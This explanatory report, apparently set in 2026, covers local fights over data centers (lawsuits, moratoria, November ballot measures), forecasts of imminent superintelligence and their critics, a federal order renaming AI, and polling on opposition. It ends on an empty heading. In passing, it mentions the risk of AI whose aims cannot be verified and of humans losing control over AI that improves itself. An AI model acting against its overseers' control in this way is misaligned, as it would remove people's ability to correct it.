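The agreement may have been a good one, since Google was paying to upgrade the water system. Residents could still fairly complain that their council voted on it before they could find out how much water was involved.

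### When a town refuses

In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, Michigan, voted 4–1 against rezoning 575 acres of farmland for a data center. The developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued two days later, arguing that the township was illegally excluding a legitimate use of land. The township, which has only a few thousand residents, settled in October. It let the project go ahead in return for limits on noise and water use and about $14 million for fire departments, farmland preservation and other local causes. In December state regulators approved the electricity contracts without the full hearing that opponents wanted. The data center is a $16 billion project for Oracle and OpenAI, according to Mural (2026) in *Harvard scholar*.

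The settlement gave Saline Township much of what residents elsewhere ask for, but people kept protesting. Landowners have rights too, and a board that refuses a lawful use of their land without good reason can lose in court. The township settled before a judge had ruled on its refusal, so residents never found out whether they had the right to refuse.

Hill County, Texas, passed a data center moratorium of up to a year in May 2026 and rescinded it two weeks later, after a developer sued for $100 million. In *Texas county rescinds its data center moratorium after $100 million lawsuit*, Goldenstein (2026) reported that the commissioners instead adopted a checklist for developers, which the head of the county government thought had a stronger legal basis. Texas counties have very little power over land use. According to Mural, Hood County officials rejected a six-month moratorium after a state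 senator urged the attorney general to prevent it.

The two sides in these disputes also have very different resources. *NY Just Passed a Moratorium on Data Centers*, an online petition, says that billion-dollar technology companies are "steamrolling" planning boards of rural volunteers. "Steamrolling" is a campaigner's word, but a $100 million lawsuit is a serious threat to a rural county whether or not the developer would win.

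Residents who petition to overrule their officials can also run into legal obstacles. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* lists several cases. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that voters couldn't hold a referendum on tax incentives for a data center. The town clerk in Marana, Arizona, rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions left out the legal descriptions of the land. In Mason, Michigan, 700 people signed a petition against a data center ordinance they thought was too weak. The council repealed the ordinance, which avoided a public vote, and the mayor pointed out that the council could re-enact it at the next meeting. By contrast, petitioners in Frederick County, Maryland, needed 15,611 valid signatures and collected 21,029.

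### Local and state pauses

Many local governments have used moratoria to gain time. Merrillville, Indiana, adopted a one-year moratorium to see how a project next door turned out. Near Detroit, the Ypsilanti Community Utilities Authority halted water and sewer services to data centers for a year, which blocked a site that the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory wanted. The university then proposed a site in the next town, Mullenbach reports. This is called leakage, when construction blocked in one place moves to another. The next town buys some of its water from the same authority, so the dispute may continue there.

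Voters have also removed officials who supported data centers. Several council members in Festus, Missouri, lost their seats in April 2026. Utah's Senate president, Stuart Adams, lost his seat in June after helping a very large project win approval.

New York and Texas both paused approvals in the summer of 2026, and both pauses were narrower than headlines suggested. In June, New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on state permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). The bill passed 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly, but Gov. Kathy Hochul issued her own order in July instead, with a threshold of 50 megawatts. In early November, the environmental coalition NY Renews was still asking her to sign the bill.

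Hochul's order stops the state's environmental agency from issuing discretionary permits, including many for air and water, unless the application was already complete. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026), a law firm's guide for developers, notes that the order does not affect local permits, so a project that needs no discretionary state permit may still go ahead. The order also exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. The governor's press release said the pause would last up to a year, but it lasts until the state finishes an environmental study, for which the order sets no deadline. The next fixed dates are for related work on grid connections, with a technical conference due by December 31, 2026, and a policy paper by February 12, 2027.

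On August 3, Texas Gov. Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers waiting to connect to the state's grid. Developers would have to disclose who owned each project, what tax breaks it would get and how much power and water it would use. Cobler (2026), in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*, reported that Abbott cited some data centers' failure to comply with a state survey of their water and power use. So regulators as well as residents had trouble getting basic facts.

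The audit turned out to cover only 250 to 300 of the more than 1,800 projects in the queue, and the grid operator, ERCOT, had already planned to check those. Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to pause permit approvals for data centers. He lost his bid for re-election on November 3, and two weeks later the agency had resumed its reviews, according to *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers* (Foxhall, 2026). ERCOT had expected to finish the audit in December. *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause* (Focal News, 2026), from a small outlet, reported that the audit was already finished and that Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had promised a new moratorium in January.

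### The ballot measures of November 3, 2026

Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium too, but the governor vetoed it. MultiState, a firm that tracks state policy, noted that communities across the country were then turning to ballot measures. By August 11, voters had decided four local measures, and a majority favored tighter limits each time. On November 3, 41 measures in 10 states concerned data centers, and all but one went against the data centers, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

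Ohio had 21 of the measures. Granville, Urbana and three other communities there approved outright bans, while Sunbury, Defiance and two others banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. Some of the seven measures in Illinois were nonbinding advisory questions. Voters in Janesville, Wisconsin, gained the right to approve or reject any project over $450 million on a city-owned former General Motors site, where a developer had proposed an $8 billion data center campus. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review requirements for industrial developments, including data centers.

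These results are good evidence that opposition in those places went well beyond the people who attend meetings. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reported that 77% of voters across all the measures rejected data center development, and a midterm election draws far more people than a council hearing.

The results are weaker evidence about the country as a whole. More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, so opponents chose many of the places, presumably including some where they expected to win. The 77% is about ten points higher than the two-thirds who oppose a local data center in national polls, and the difference could be due to where the votes took place. Winning 40 of 41 measures is also less surprising than it looks, because if two-thirds of people are opposed on average, most towns would vote against data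 centers wherever the measures appeared.

The results are also hard to add together because the questions were so different. Redbud Consulting's online tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), classed each answer as either "restrict" or "allow", which works for counting wins but treats a ban and a nonbinding question as the same thing. Mahoney overstates the results when he writes that voters everywhere except Harwood either banned construction or halted all planned facilities.

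The ballots also didn't record voters' reasons. Someone who votes for a ban may want quiet nights, lower bills or less AI, and might have accepted the same project on better terms if the ballot had offered that. The votes in Janesville and, earlier in the year, Port Washington, Wisconsin, came closest to testing the complaint about democracy, because they were about whether residents should get a vote in future. Port Washington's measure requires voter approval for special tax districts costing $10 million or more, and it passed by 66% to 34%. But opponents of particular data centers campaigned for both measures, so some supporters may have wanted a vote mainly because they expected to win it.

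### The case against a local veto

A town that refuses a data center affects people elsewhere. MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* (2026) warns that successful restrictions could substantially reduce AI capacity. Neighbors bear most of the noise and disruption, while the benefits go to millions of users who have little reason to attend a hearing in another town. If every town can refuse, the country could end up with fewer data centers than most people want.

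This argument depends on what most people want. Trapnell cites a Bowling Green State University poll from October 2026 in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers. People might still want the services that data centers provide but prefer to have the buildings somewhere else. Even some opponents of a ban think that the anger has real causes. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Data Center Fight Heads Toward Ballot* (2026) quotes one of the association's directors, who argued against shutting out technology investment but said that such frustration "does not come out of nowhere".

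Public hearings can also give a misleading picture of local opinion. The political scientists Katherine Levine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer studied the minutes of planning and zoning meetings in 97 Massachusetts cities and towns. The people who spoke about new housing were older than other voters and more likely to be men and homeowners. Only about 15% spoke in favor, although most of the state's voters had voted to keep an affordable-housing law in 2010. A determined minority could dominate data center hearings in the same way. But this is less likely to explain the opposition, at least in the towns that voted in November, because the wider electorate there also opposed data centers.

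That Massachusetts law is an example of pre-emption, in which a higher level of government limits what a lower one can decide. It lets developers of affordable housing get around local zoning. In 2025, West Virginia reduced local governments' power to regulate data centers, while New Hampshire's legislature defeated a comparable bill in May 2026. Pre-emption can be defended as democratic because state legislators answer to everyone in the state, including people who never attend the hearing but share the power grid and the tax revenue. The same defense applies to a statewide pause, which can stop a town from getting a data center it wants.

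Congress lets a federal commission approve interstate gas pipelines over local objections. Without that power, one county could block a pipeline that crosses several states. A data center can usually go somewhere else, so this reason for overriding a town is weaker.

Fairness between towns is a better reason for deciding at a higher level. If every town has a veto but only some can afford lawyers, projects will tend to end up in the towns that can't, which could worsen the racial disparity between counties that Kaul found. A statewide limit on noise or turbine emissions would protect towns with or without lawyers, though it wouldn't satisfy residents who want the right to refuse a project.

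### A say over AI itself

The writer Astra Taylor and the organizer Saul Levin argue that the fight over data centers is about democracy, and that people should have a say in AI itself as well as the buildings. This demand is separate from the one about rezoning, because a resident could get a fair hearing, see all the contracts and win a vote on the project, and still have no influence over how a handful of companies develop a technology that may change her job and her children's schooling.

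A zoning board can't give her that influence. It regulates land use, so it can limit noise, height or traffic, but a refusal based on what the computers will calculate would be hard to defend in court. The board may not know what the company plans to train there, and the company can change its plans after the building opens. The board also doesn't represent most of the people AI affects. If Saline Township could veto OpenAI's next model, a few thousand people would be deciding for hundreds of millions, which is much the same problem as leaving the decision to the company.

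Local fights can still bring the question to officials who represent more people. Ruddock notes in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026) that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for pauses, and that Democrats won control of Georgia's utility commission after campaigns in which data centers' effect on bills was a major issue. She also cautions that statewide victories rarely depend on a single issue. In Congress, the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would halt construction nationally.

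But utility commissions and construction pauses still deal with electricity and buildings. To give people a direct say over AI, legislators would have to write laws about the models themselves, such as what tests a company must run before it releases one. They could pass such laws whether or not they stopped data centers in their state.

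## Is talk of imminent superintelligence hyperbole?

Some of it is. People who say that superintelligence is near usually make four claims at once, and the evidence for them is very uneven:

- Feasibility: people can build superintelligence at all.
- Timing: it will arrive by a particular date, usually within a few years.
- Effect: it will bring abundance, mass unemployment or extinction.
- Action: governments and companies should therefore build faster, or stop.

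Nobody has to accept all four together. An engineer might expect superintelligence within three years but think it will change less than people hope. A philosopher might think it would be wonderful but expect it to take a century.

A combined claim is also less likely to be true than either of its parts. Suppose a developer tells a county that superintelligence will cure most cancers by 2032. If superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving in time, and then a 40% chance of producing the cures by the deadline, the promise has a 20% chance of coming true. Neither part sounds far-fetched, so listeners may not notice how unlikely the combination is.

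### Can anyone build it?

Sam Altman has said that OpenAI is aiming for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word", as Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) noted in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI outstrips people within a few years. Superintelligence seems possible in principle, because human brains are physical objects that evolved under tight limits on size and energy, and there is no good reason to think that the cleverest people have reached the limit of intelligence. It was harder to know whether the current method, which starts by training a model on vast amounts of human writing, could take AI beyond what human experts know.

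The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are strong evidence that talk of imminent superintelligence is not hyperbole. On October 6 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to certain hard problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the proof that month in *The Mathocalypse*. The release included a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof relied on a completely new construction. In November an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

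AI can now beat the best humans at some of the hardest mental work, but superintelligence would have to do so at nearly all mental work. Mathematics is an unusually favorable case because a computer can check a proof. A company can therefore let a model make a huge number of attempts in training and reward the ones that succeed. No program can check a peace plan or a school reform in the same way. Even so, dismissing superintelligence as science fiction now requires more justification than believing it is possible.

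### When might it arrive?

By April 2025, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive within five years, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues. AGI usually means AI about as capable as people at most mental work, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* reported "strong progress toward creating an automated AI researcher by March of 2028".

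The most detailed public forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have the best human team in the world with no AI. The update also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development down by much.

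Their biggest reason was an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR thought Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If speed-ups multiply, AI's contribution is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. They then estimated an arrival date in several ways.

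| Method | Arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent rate of improvement in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the trend in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Continue the trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

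Several of the methods start from figures about one company, so the agreement between these dates is only limited reassurance. METR also said it would not be surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. By the same arithmetic, AI's contribution could be anywhere from about 1.2-fold to 2.4-fold, and at the low end the new forecast would lose much of its basis. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the group's own model had put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November below 4%. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high. Lifland and colleagues mostly believed the estimate, but acknowledged that they had published in a hurry and might have made mistakes.

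The group's dates have moved before. In a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can still be unlikely. If 2027 had a 15% chance and every other year had less, there would be an 85% chance that AGI would not arrive in 2027. By February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s. By the spring, Kokotajlo's had moved to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

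The group has also graded its own predictions, which few forecasters do. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure the group later raised to about 75%. They had expected scores on one coding test to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, grew slightly faster than they had predicted, and by November 2026 they calculated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Because they have been wrong in both directions, a skeptic can't fairly accuse them of always exaggerating, but their exact dates are too unreliable to plan around.

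OpenAI's figures on research tasks are a useful check because they measure work that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) finished. In October 2026, its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Results varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the coding tasks for inference (running a finished model for its users). eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* noted that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the six months before OpenAI's September report had needed a person to step in at least once.

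A 46% success rate on single tasks is impressive, but it can mean a much lower rate on whole projects. If a project needed five such tasks in a row, each independent of the others, the agents would finish it unaided about 2% of the time. At 90% per task, they would finish it 59% of the time. The real numbers would differ because agents can retry and people can correct them, but the arithmetic explains why OpenAI still needs its researchers and why a fairly ordinary improvement in reliability could quickly change that.

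OpenAI benefits when investors believe it is advancing fast, so outsiders have reason to be wary of its measurements. But publishing a 75% failure rate doesn't obviously serve that interest. The company also warned that AI research has many bottlenecks and that overall progress probably won't keep up with these numbers. eWeek pointed out that OpenAI's computing power grew over the same period, which makes it hard to isolate the agents' share of the gains.

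### Uncertain forecasts and overstated ones

A forecast is uncertain if it gives more than one outcome a serious chance. It is overstated if it gives an outcome a higher chance than the evidence supports. People often treat these as the same fault. A forecaster who gives superintelligence a 50% chance by some date admits far more uncertainty than one who says flatly that it will come, but the 50% would still be overstated if the evidence supported only 5%.

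On this test, "AI may well beat top experts at nearly everything before 2028" is not hyperbole in December 2026. The evidence is thin in places, but several sources support the same conclusion. "Superintelligence will arrive in 2027" is hyperbole, because even the AI Futures Project's forecast doesn't support it. The full title of the group's update encourages this mistake a little, because it includes the words *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All* and omits the assumption that nobody slows down.

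Altman's statement in 2025 that "the takeoff has started" was overstated when he made it. One scenario in the November update assumes that AI was speeding up progress by only about 1.2 times as late as May 2026, a year after he wrote. His statement would be much easier to defend now, while confident denials have become harder to defend. An official who assures a town that nothing like superintelligence could arrive in the next decade also claims more than anyone knows.

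### What would it do?

The boldest claims are about AI's effects. Altman has written of a "glorious future". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could deliver a century of progress in biology and medicine within a few years. In 2025 he warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. At the other extreme, the AI safety campaigners Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

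Company leaders make alarming claims as well as hopeful ones. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently wrote that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity can maintain control" over AI that improved itself without any constraints (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Meta is building Hyperion in Louisiana. Wang's warning doesn't contradict that project, because he was writing about unconstrained self-improvement, but a resident of Richland Parish could reasonably ask what constraints Meta has in mind.

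Nobody has built a superintelligence, so all the evidence about its effects is indirect. The case for catastrophe starts from the fact that developers can't yet reliably specify or verify a model's aims. Lifland and colleagues think that companies are not on track to solve this for a superhuman AI researcher. That is a good reason to take the risk seriously, but it doesn't establish that "everyone dies", because partial failures, lucky escapes and timely government action are still possible. The case for abundance has a similar gap, because people might be slow to act on what a machine works out, or never act on it.

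### The sceptics

The best-known sceptical argument comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared AI with electricity and the internet and expected its largest effects to take decades, because inventions must first be turned into useful products, and people and organizations are then slow to change what they do. Factories that replaced a steam engine with an electric motor in the 1890s gained little at first. The big gains came decades later, when owners redesigned whole buildings around many small motors.

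Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. At a machine learning conference in July 2026, Narayanan put AI on the scale of the industrial revolution and told the audience, "We're not AI skeptics." He also said that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, as an example. But Narayanan (2026) argued in *What will be left for us to work on?* that even then, no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

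Their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), is also the most directly relevant to the AI Futures forecast. They argue that there is a "growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks", and that most tests of automated research use verifiable tasks. When they asked leading agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They also say that some of the industry's fiercest critics share its assumption that superintelligence would remove every practical obstacle.

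Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may well find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because bodies take time to respond and regulators want evidence of safety, so cures could arrive years after superintelligence does. Kapoor and colleagues want to speed up testing too. Their criticism is somewhat unfair to Amodei, whose essay discusses trials and other bottlenecks at length, but it fits many shorter versions of his promise.

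The proofs of autumn 2026 are consistent with most of this argument. Proofs are the clearest case of verifiable work, so Narayanan and Kapoor can say that they would expect rapid progress there. But the results make it harder to read "verifiable" as "routine", since the Unique Games proof required an idea that specialists had failed to find for years. The theory also risks becoming untestable if each new achievement is called verifiable after the fact. Kapoor and colleagues avoid this by setting open-ended tests and planning to repeat them with newer models. If reviewers start accepting the papers, the discontinuity that Narayanan set aside will look much closer.

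In their book *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call artificial intelligence "a bill of goods you are being sold to line someone's pockets". They describe language models as "synthetic text extruding machines" that produce plausible sequences of words without any understanding. They regard both utopian and apocalyptic predictions about AI as hype for the same products.

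The recent results weaken this argument more. A proof checker accepts only valid steps, however plausible the words sound, so a system that had only learned to sound like a mathematician would fail. Bender and Hanna could reply that the system still understands nothing, and they may be right, depending on what understanding is. But if a machine can settle the Riemann hypothesis without understanding, we can no longer infer what it can't do from its lack of understanding. Their point about motives holds up better, because companies that sell AI do profit from inflated expectations, and a proof in number theory doesn't make a developer's promise to a county more reliable.

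Other critics think Narayanan and Kapoor concede too much. Watters (2026), a writer on education technology, objected to the label itself in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, treating it as rhetoric. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, thinks the label fits how people are adopting generative AI, a process he finds so ordinary that it is boring. Vinsel may be right about the past few years, but adoption so far is a weak guide to what would happen if AI began to do most AI research.

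### From forecast to building programme

The promise of superintelligence is powerful in arguments about building data centers because the stakes are large enough to make a neighbor's complaint about noise seem petty. Roughly 1,700 Americans die of cancer every day. If superintelligence would end those deaths, and one more data center would bring it a day closer, then blocking that data center would lead to about 1,700 more deaths in the United States alone.

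But the 1,700 has to be multiplied by the chance that superintelligence arrives at all, and by the chance that it cures cancer. Delays in clinical trials may cancel out a day gained in the laboratory. A single data center also may not bring a cure forward by a day, especially if the company would otherwise build it somewhere else. The expected benefit might still be more than zero, but nobody who uses the argument at a public meeting has shown how large it is. Opponents can make a similar argument by multiplying a small chance of extinction by eight billion people, but they also need to estimate how much one data center adds to the risk.

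Officials more often talk about a race. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, linked that race to China and to construction. It warned that American energy capacity had stagnated while China rapidly built out its grid, and its slogan for infrastructure was "Build, Baby, Build!" In November President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to use AI in science. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), described the country as "in a race for global technology dominance" and the effort as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". A month later, in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he tied leadership in AI to "national and economic security and dominance across many domains".

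Supporters of building data centers have a serious argument. If AI gives a decisive military or economic advantage to whoever develops it first, most Americans would prefer that it not be the Chinese government, and computing power is one of the main things a developer needs. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States hosted about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Supporters can say that this lead exists because American companies built quickly.

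But a lead can also be a reason to take more care. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed this with a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team far ahead can choose a high s and still win, while teams that are nearly level are tempted to cut safety to almost nothing. Real countries are more complicated, but the model shows why being in a race isn't enough to decide how fast a country should develop AI. Lifland and colleagues add that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training method, and perhaps the model itself, in which case racing ahead would also help China.

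The race argument for approving a particular site quickly also works best if the race ends in a fairly narrow window around 2030. A large data center often takes years to get through permits, construction and grid connection. A site that wins its rezoning next spring will probably open too late to affect a race decided in 2027, while a race that lasts another 20 years leaves time for a proper hearing. Supporters could answer that the winner will also need computers to *run* its AI. That is true, but it is an argument about using superintelligence, not about reaching it first.

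People who agree about when superintelligence might arrive can want opposite things, because deciding what to do depends on values as well as evidence. Lifland and colleagues think it is "incredibly urgent to pause" or substantially slow the most advanced AI development. OpenAI is trying to automate its own research and expects great benefits, yet it says rapid self-improvement is not necessarily "an outcome we should pursue". Whether the warnings distract people from present harms and whether they caused the backlash are separate questions.

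### The government's new name for AI

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, an executive order that requires federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) quotes a clause under which the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms.

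Trump had told the United Nations that the "use of the word 'artificial' makes intelligence fake", according to Schwartz (2026), in *'Artificial' or 'super'?*. His order renaming AI to "super intelligence" gives a more formal reason, that today's systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when people first adopted the old term. But Politico's reporters, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), called the order an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development".

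The order renames AI but keeps the existing statutory definition, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people set, which arguably includes an email spam filter. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), so the draft was due on November 28.

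Officials haven't agreed on which term to use. Gov. Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Federal agencies have mostly complied with Trump's order, but Giella found both terms on their websites. The Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their descriptions. Rep. Ted Lieu of California predicted that Congress would use the new term only for a model close to or past "the high bar of super intelligence".

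The new name makes it easy to confuse the two meanings. A supporter of building can cite the White House's announcement of "a new era of Super Intelligence" as if the forecasts had come true, when the government has only renamed existing AI, including spam filters. The confusion can also hurt campaigners. Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, which sounds like a ban on every chatbot and fraud detector in the country to someone who has adopted the federal usage.

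Trump has mixed the meanings himself. Giella reported that on December 4 he defended the name as more accurate, then added that the technology "might be too super" at times and called for a little care. He could have meant ordinary AI products that work alarmingly well, or machines that people might fail to control. A resident who reads that a "Super Intelligence" data center is coming to her town can't tell which meaning applies either, and the answer affects whether she should ask the developer about chatbots or about keeping control of the machines.

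## Do people oppose data centers because of the buildings or because of AI?

Americans who oppose a local data center mostly cite water, electricity and life in their town when they explain why in their own words. Some analysts accept those answers. Others think the opposition is really about AI, or about companies and officials that people don't trust. The polling supports the stated reasons better than it supports either alternative. But distrust helps explain why promises about water and bills don't end the opposition, and views of AI may influence many opponents who never mention it.

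### How opposition grew

In late 2025 the public was divided and not very interested. Stephen Ansolabehere, a political scientist at Harvard University, designed a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans that November. About 40% supported a data center in their area and 32% opposed one. On a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), the average answer was 0.51, according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026). A month later, Aton (2025) reported in *Most Americans know little about data centers, poll finds* that most people were barely paying attention.

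Pollsters who repeated their questions in 2026 found that opposition to data centers had risen sharply. Heatmap, an energy and climate news outlet, found 42% opposed in September 2025, 51% in February 2026 and about 70% in May, Futurism reported. By August it was 75%, and more than six in ten said they would strongly oppose a data center near them, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Politico's *Poll* (2026) found that opposition to a data center within three miles of home rose from 28% in January to 50% in October. In Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, the share of voters who said they would be comfortable with a new one in their community fell from 69% in 2023 to 35% in 2026, The Spokesman-Review reported.

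In the NBC News exit poll for the midterm elections, 76% of voters opposed a data center in their community (Lundry 2026, *Data Center Doldrums*). CBS News found the same overall percentage, with 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans opposed. Later in November, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* gave a much lower figure. The difference isn't good evidence that opposition fell, because pollsters have disagreed by about that much all year.

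### Why the polls disagree

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found 71% opposed in March 2026. At almost the same time, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found 49%. Most of this gap probably comes from the answer choices. Gallup gave people two answers in favor and two against. Annenberg also let them say that they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and about 30% did.

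The Annenberg and Gallup surveys agree closely among people who took a side. In Annenberg's spring survey, 49% were opposed and 21% were in favor, so opponents made up 70% of those who took a side. Gallup's figure on the same basis is 72%. By the summer, opposition had risen to 61% and support had fallen to 14%, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026).

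The same calculation doesn't explain a May survey of 6,872 registered voters, which found slightly more support for data centers than opposition. Milltown Partners, a consultancy that advises leading AI labs, conducted the survey, and Axios reported it in *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026).

| Survey | Date | Support | Oppose | Opponents among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
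| Harvard and YouGov | November 2025 | 40% | 32% | 44% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026 | 21% | 49% | 70% |
| Gallup | March 2026 | 27% | 71% | 72% |
| Milltown Partners | May 2026 | 38% | 34% | 47% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | 14% | 61% | 81% |

Milltown drew its sample from online panels and surveyed extra voters in five states with current projects, but neither fact obviously explains a gap this large. A poll that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, ran with Public First in August also found relatively low opposition, at 46%. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* still ranked data centers below every other kind of development the foundation asked about.

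Mentioning AI in the question may also raise opposition. Ipsos asked about an "AI data center" at the end of 2025 and found 47% opposed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Survey shows that nearly half of Americans don't want new data centers*. A few weeks earlier, Ansolabehere's survey had asked about a data center without mentioning AI and found 32% opposed. The two surveys differed in other ways, so the whole 15-point gap can't be attributed to the word "AI".

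Opposition also rises as data centers get closer to home. Lundry describes a Stockton University poll in which 40% of New Jersey voters opposed data centers nationally, 52% opposed them in their state and 65% opposed them in their own town. The 25-point gap between national and local opposition means that at least 38% of local opponents did not oppose data centers nationally. Someone whose main aim was to stop AI would have little reason to object less to a data center in another state.

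### Three explanations and what they predict

The building explanation is that people oppose a data center because they expect it to do their community more harm than good, whether or not they are right. The AI explanation is that people dislike or fear AI and oppose data centers as the part of AI they can do something about. The distrust explanation is that people don't believe what companies and officials tell them about issues such as water and jobs. The AI and distrust explanations are both proxy explanations, in which opposition to the building reflects a broader objection.

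| What to look at | Building | AI | Distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons people volunteer | Bills, water, noise, land | Lost jobs, fakes, loss of control | Tax breaks, secrecy, broken promises |
| What opposition follows over time | Beliefs about local effects | Views of AI | Confidence in companies and officials |
| People who like AI | Oppose about as much as others | Oppose much less | Oppose about as much as others |
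| A similar building with no link to AI | About as unwelcome | Much more welcome | Depends on who builds it |
| A promise to use no water and raise no bills | Wins many people over | Wins few | Wins only those who believe it |

One person can fit all three columns, so the shares don't have to add up to 100%. The explanations can also reinforce each other. The Ravenna speaker complained about water, but the complaint depended on thinking that a chatbot's poem was worthless. A pollster who recorded only "water" would miss that judgment about AI. People tolerate a lot of noise and traffic from a hospital, and they might tolerate more from a data center if they saw more value in AI.

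### The reasons people give

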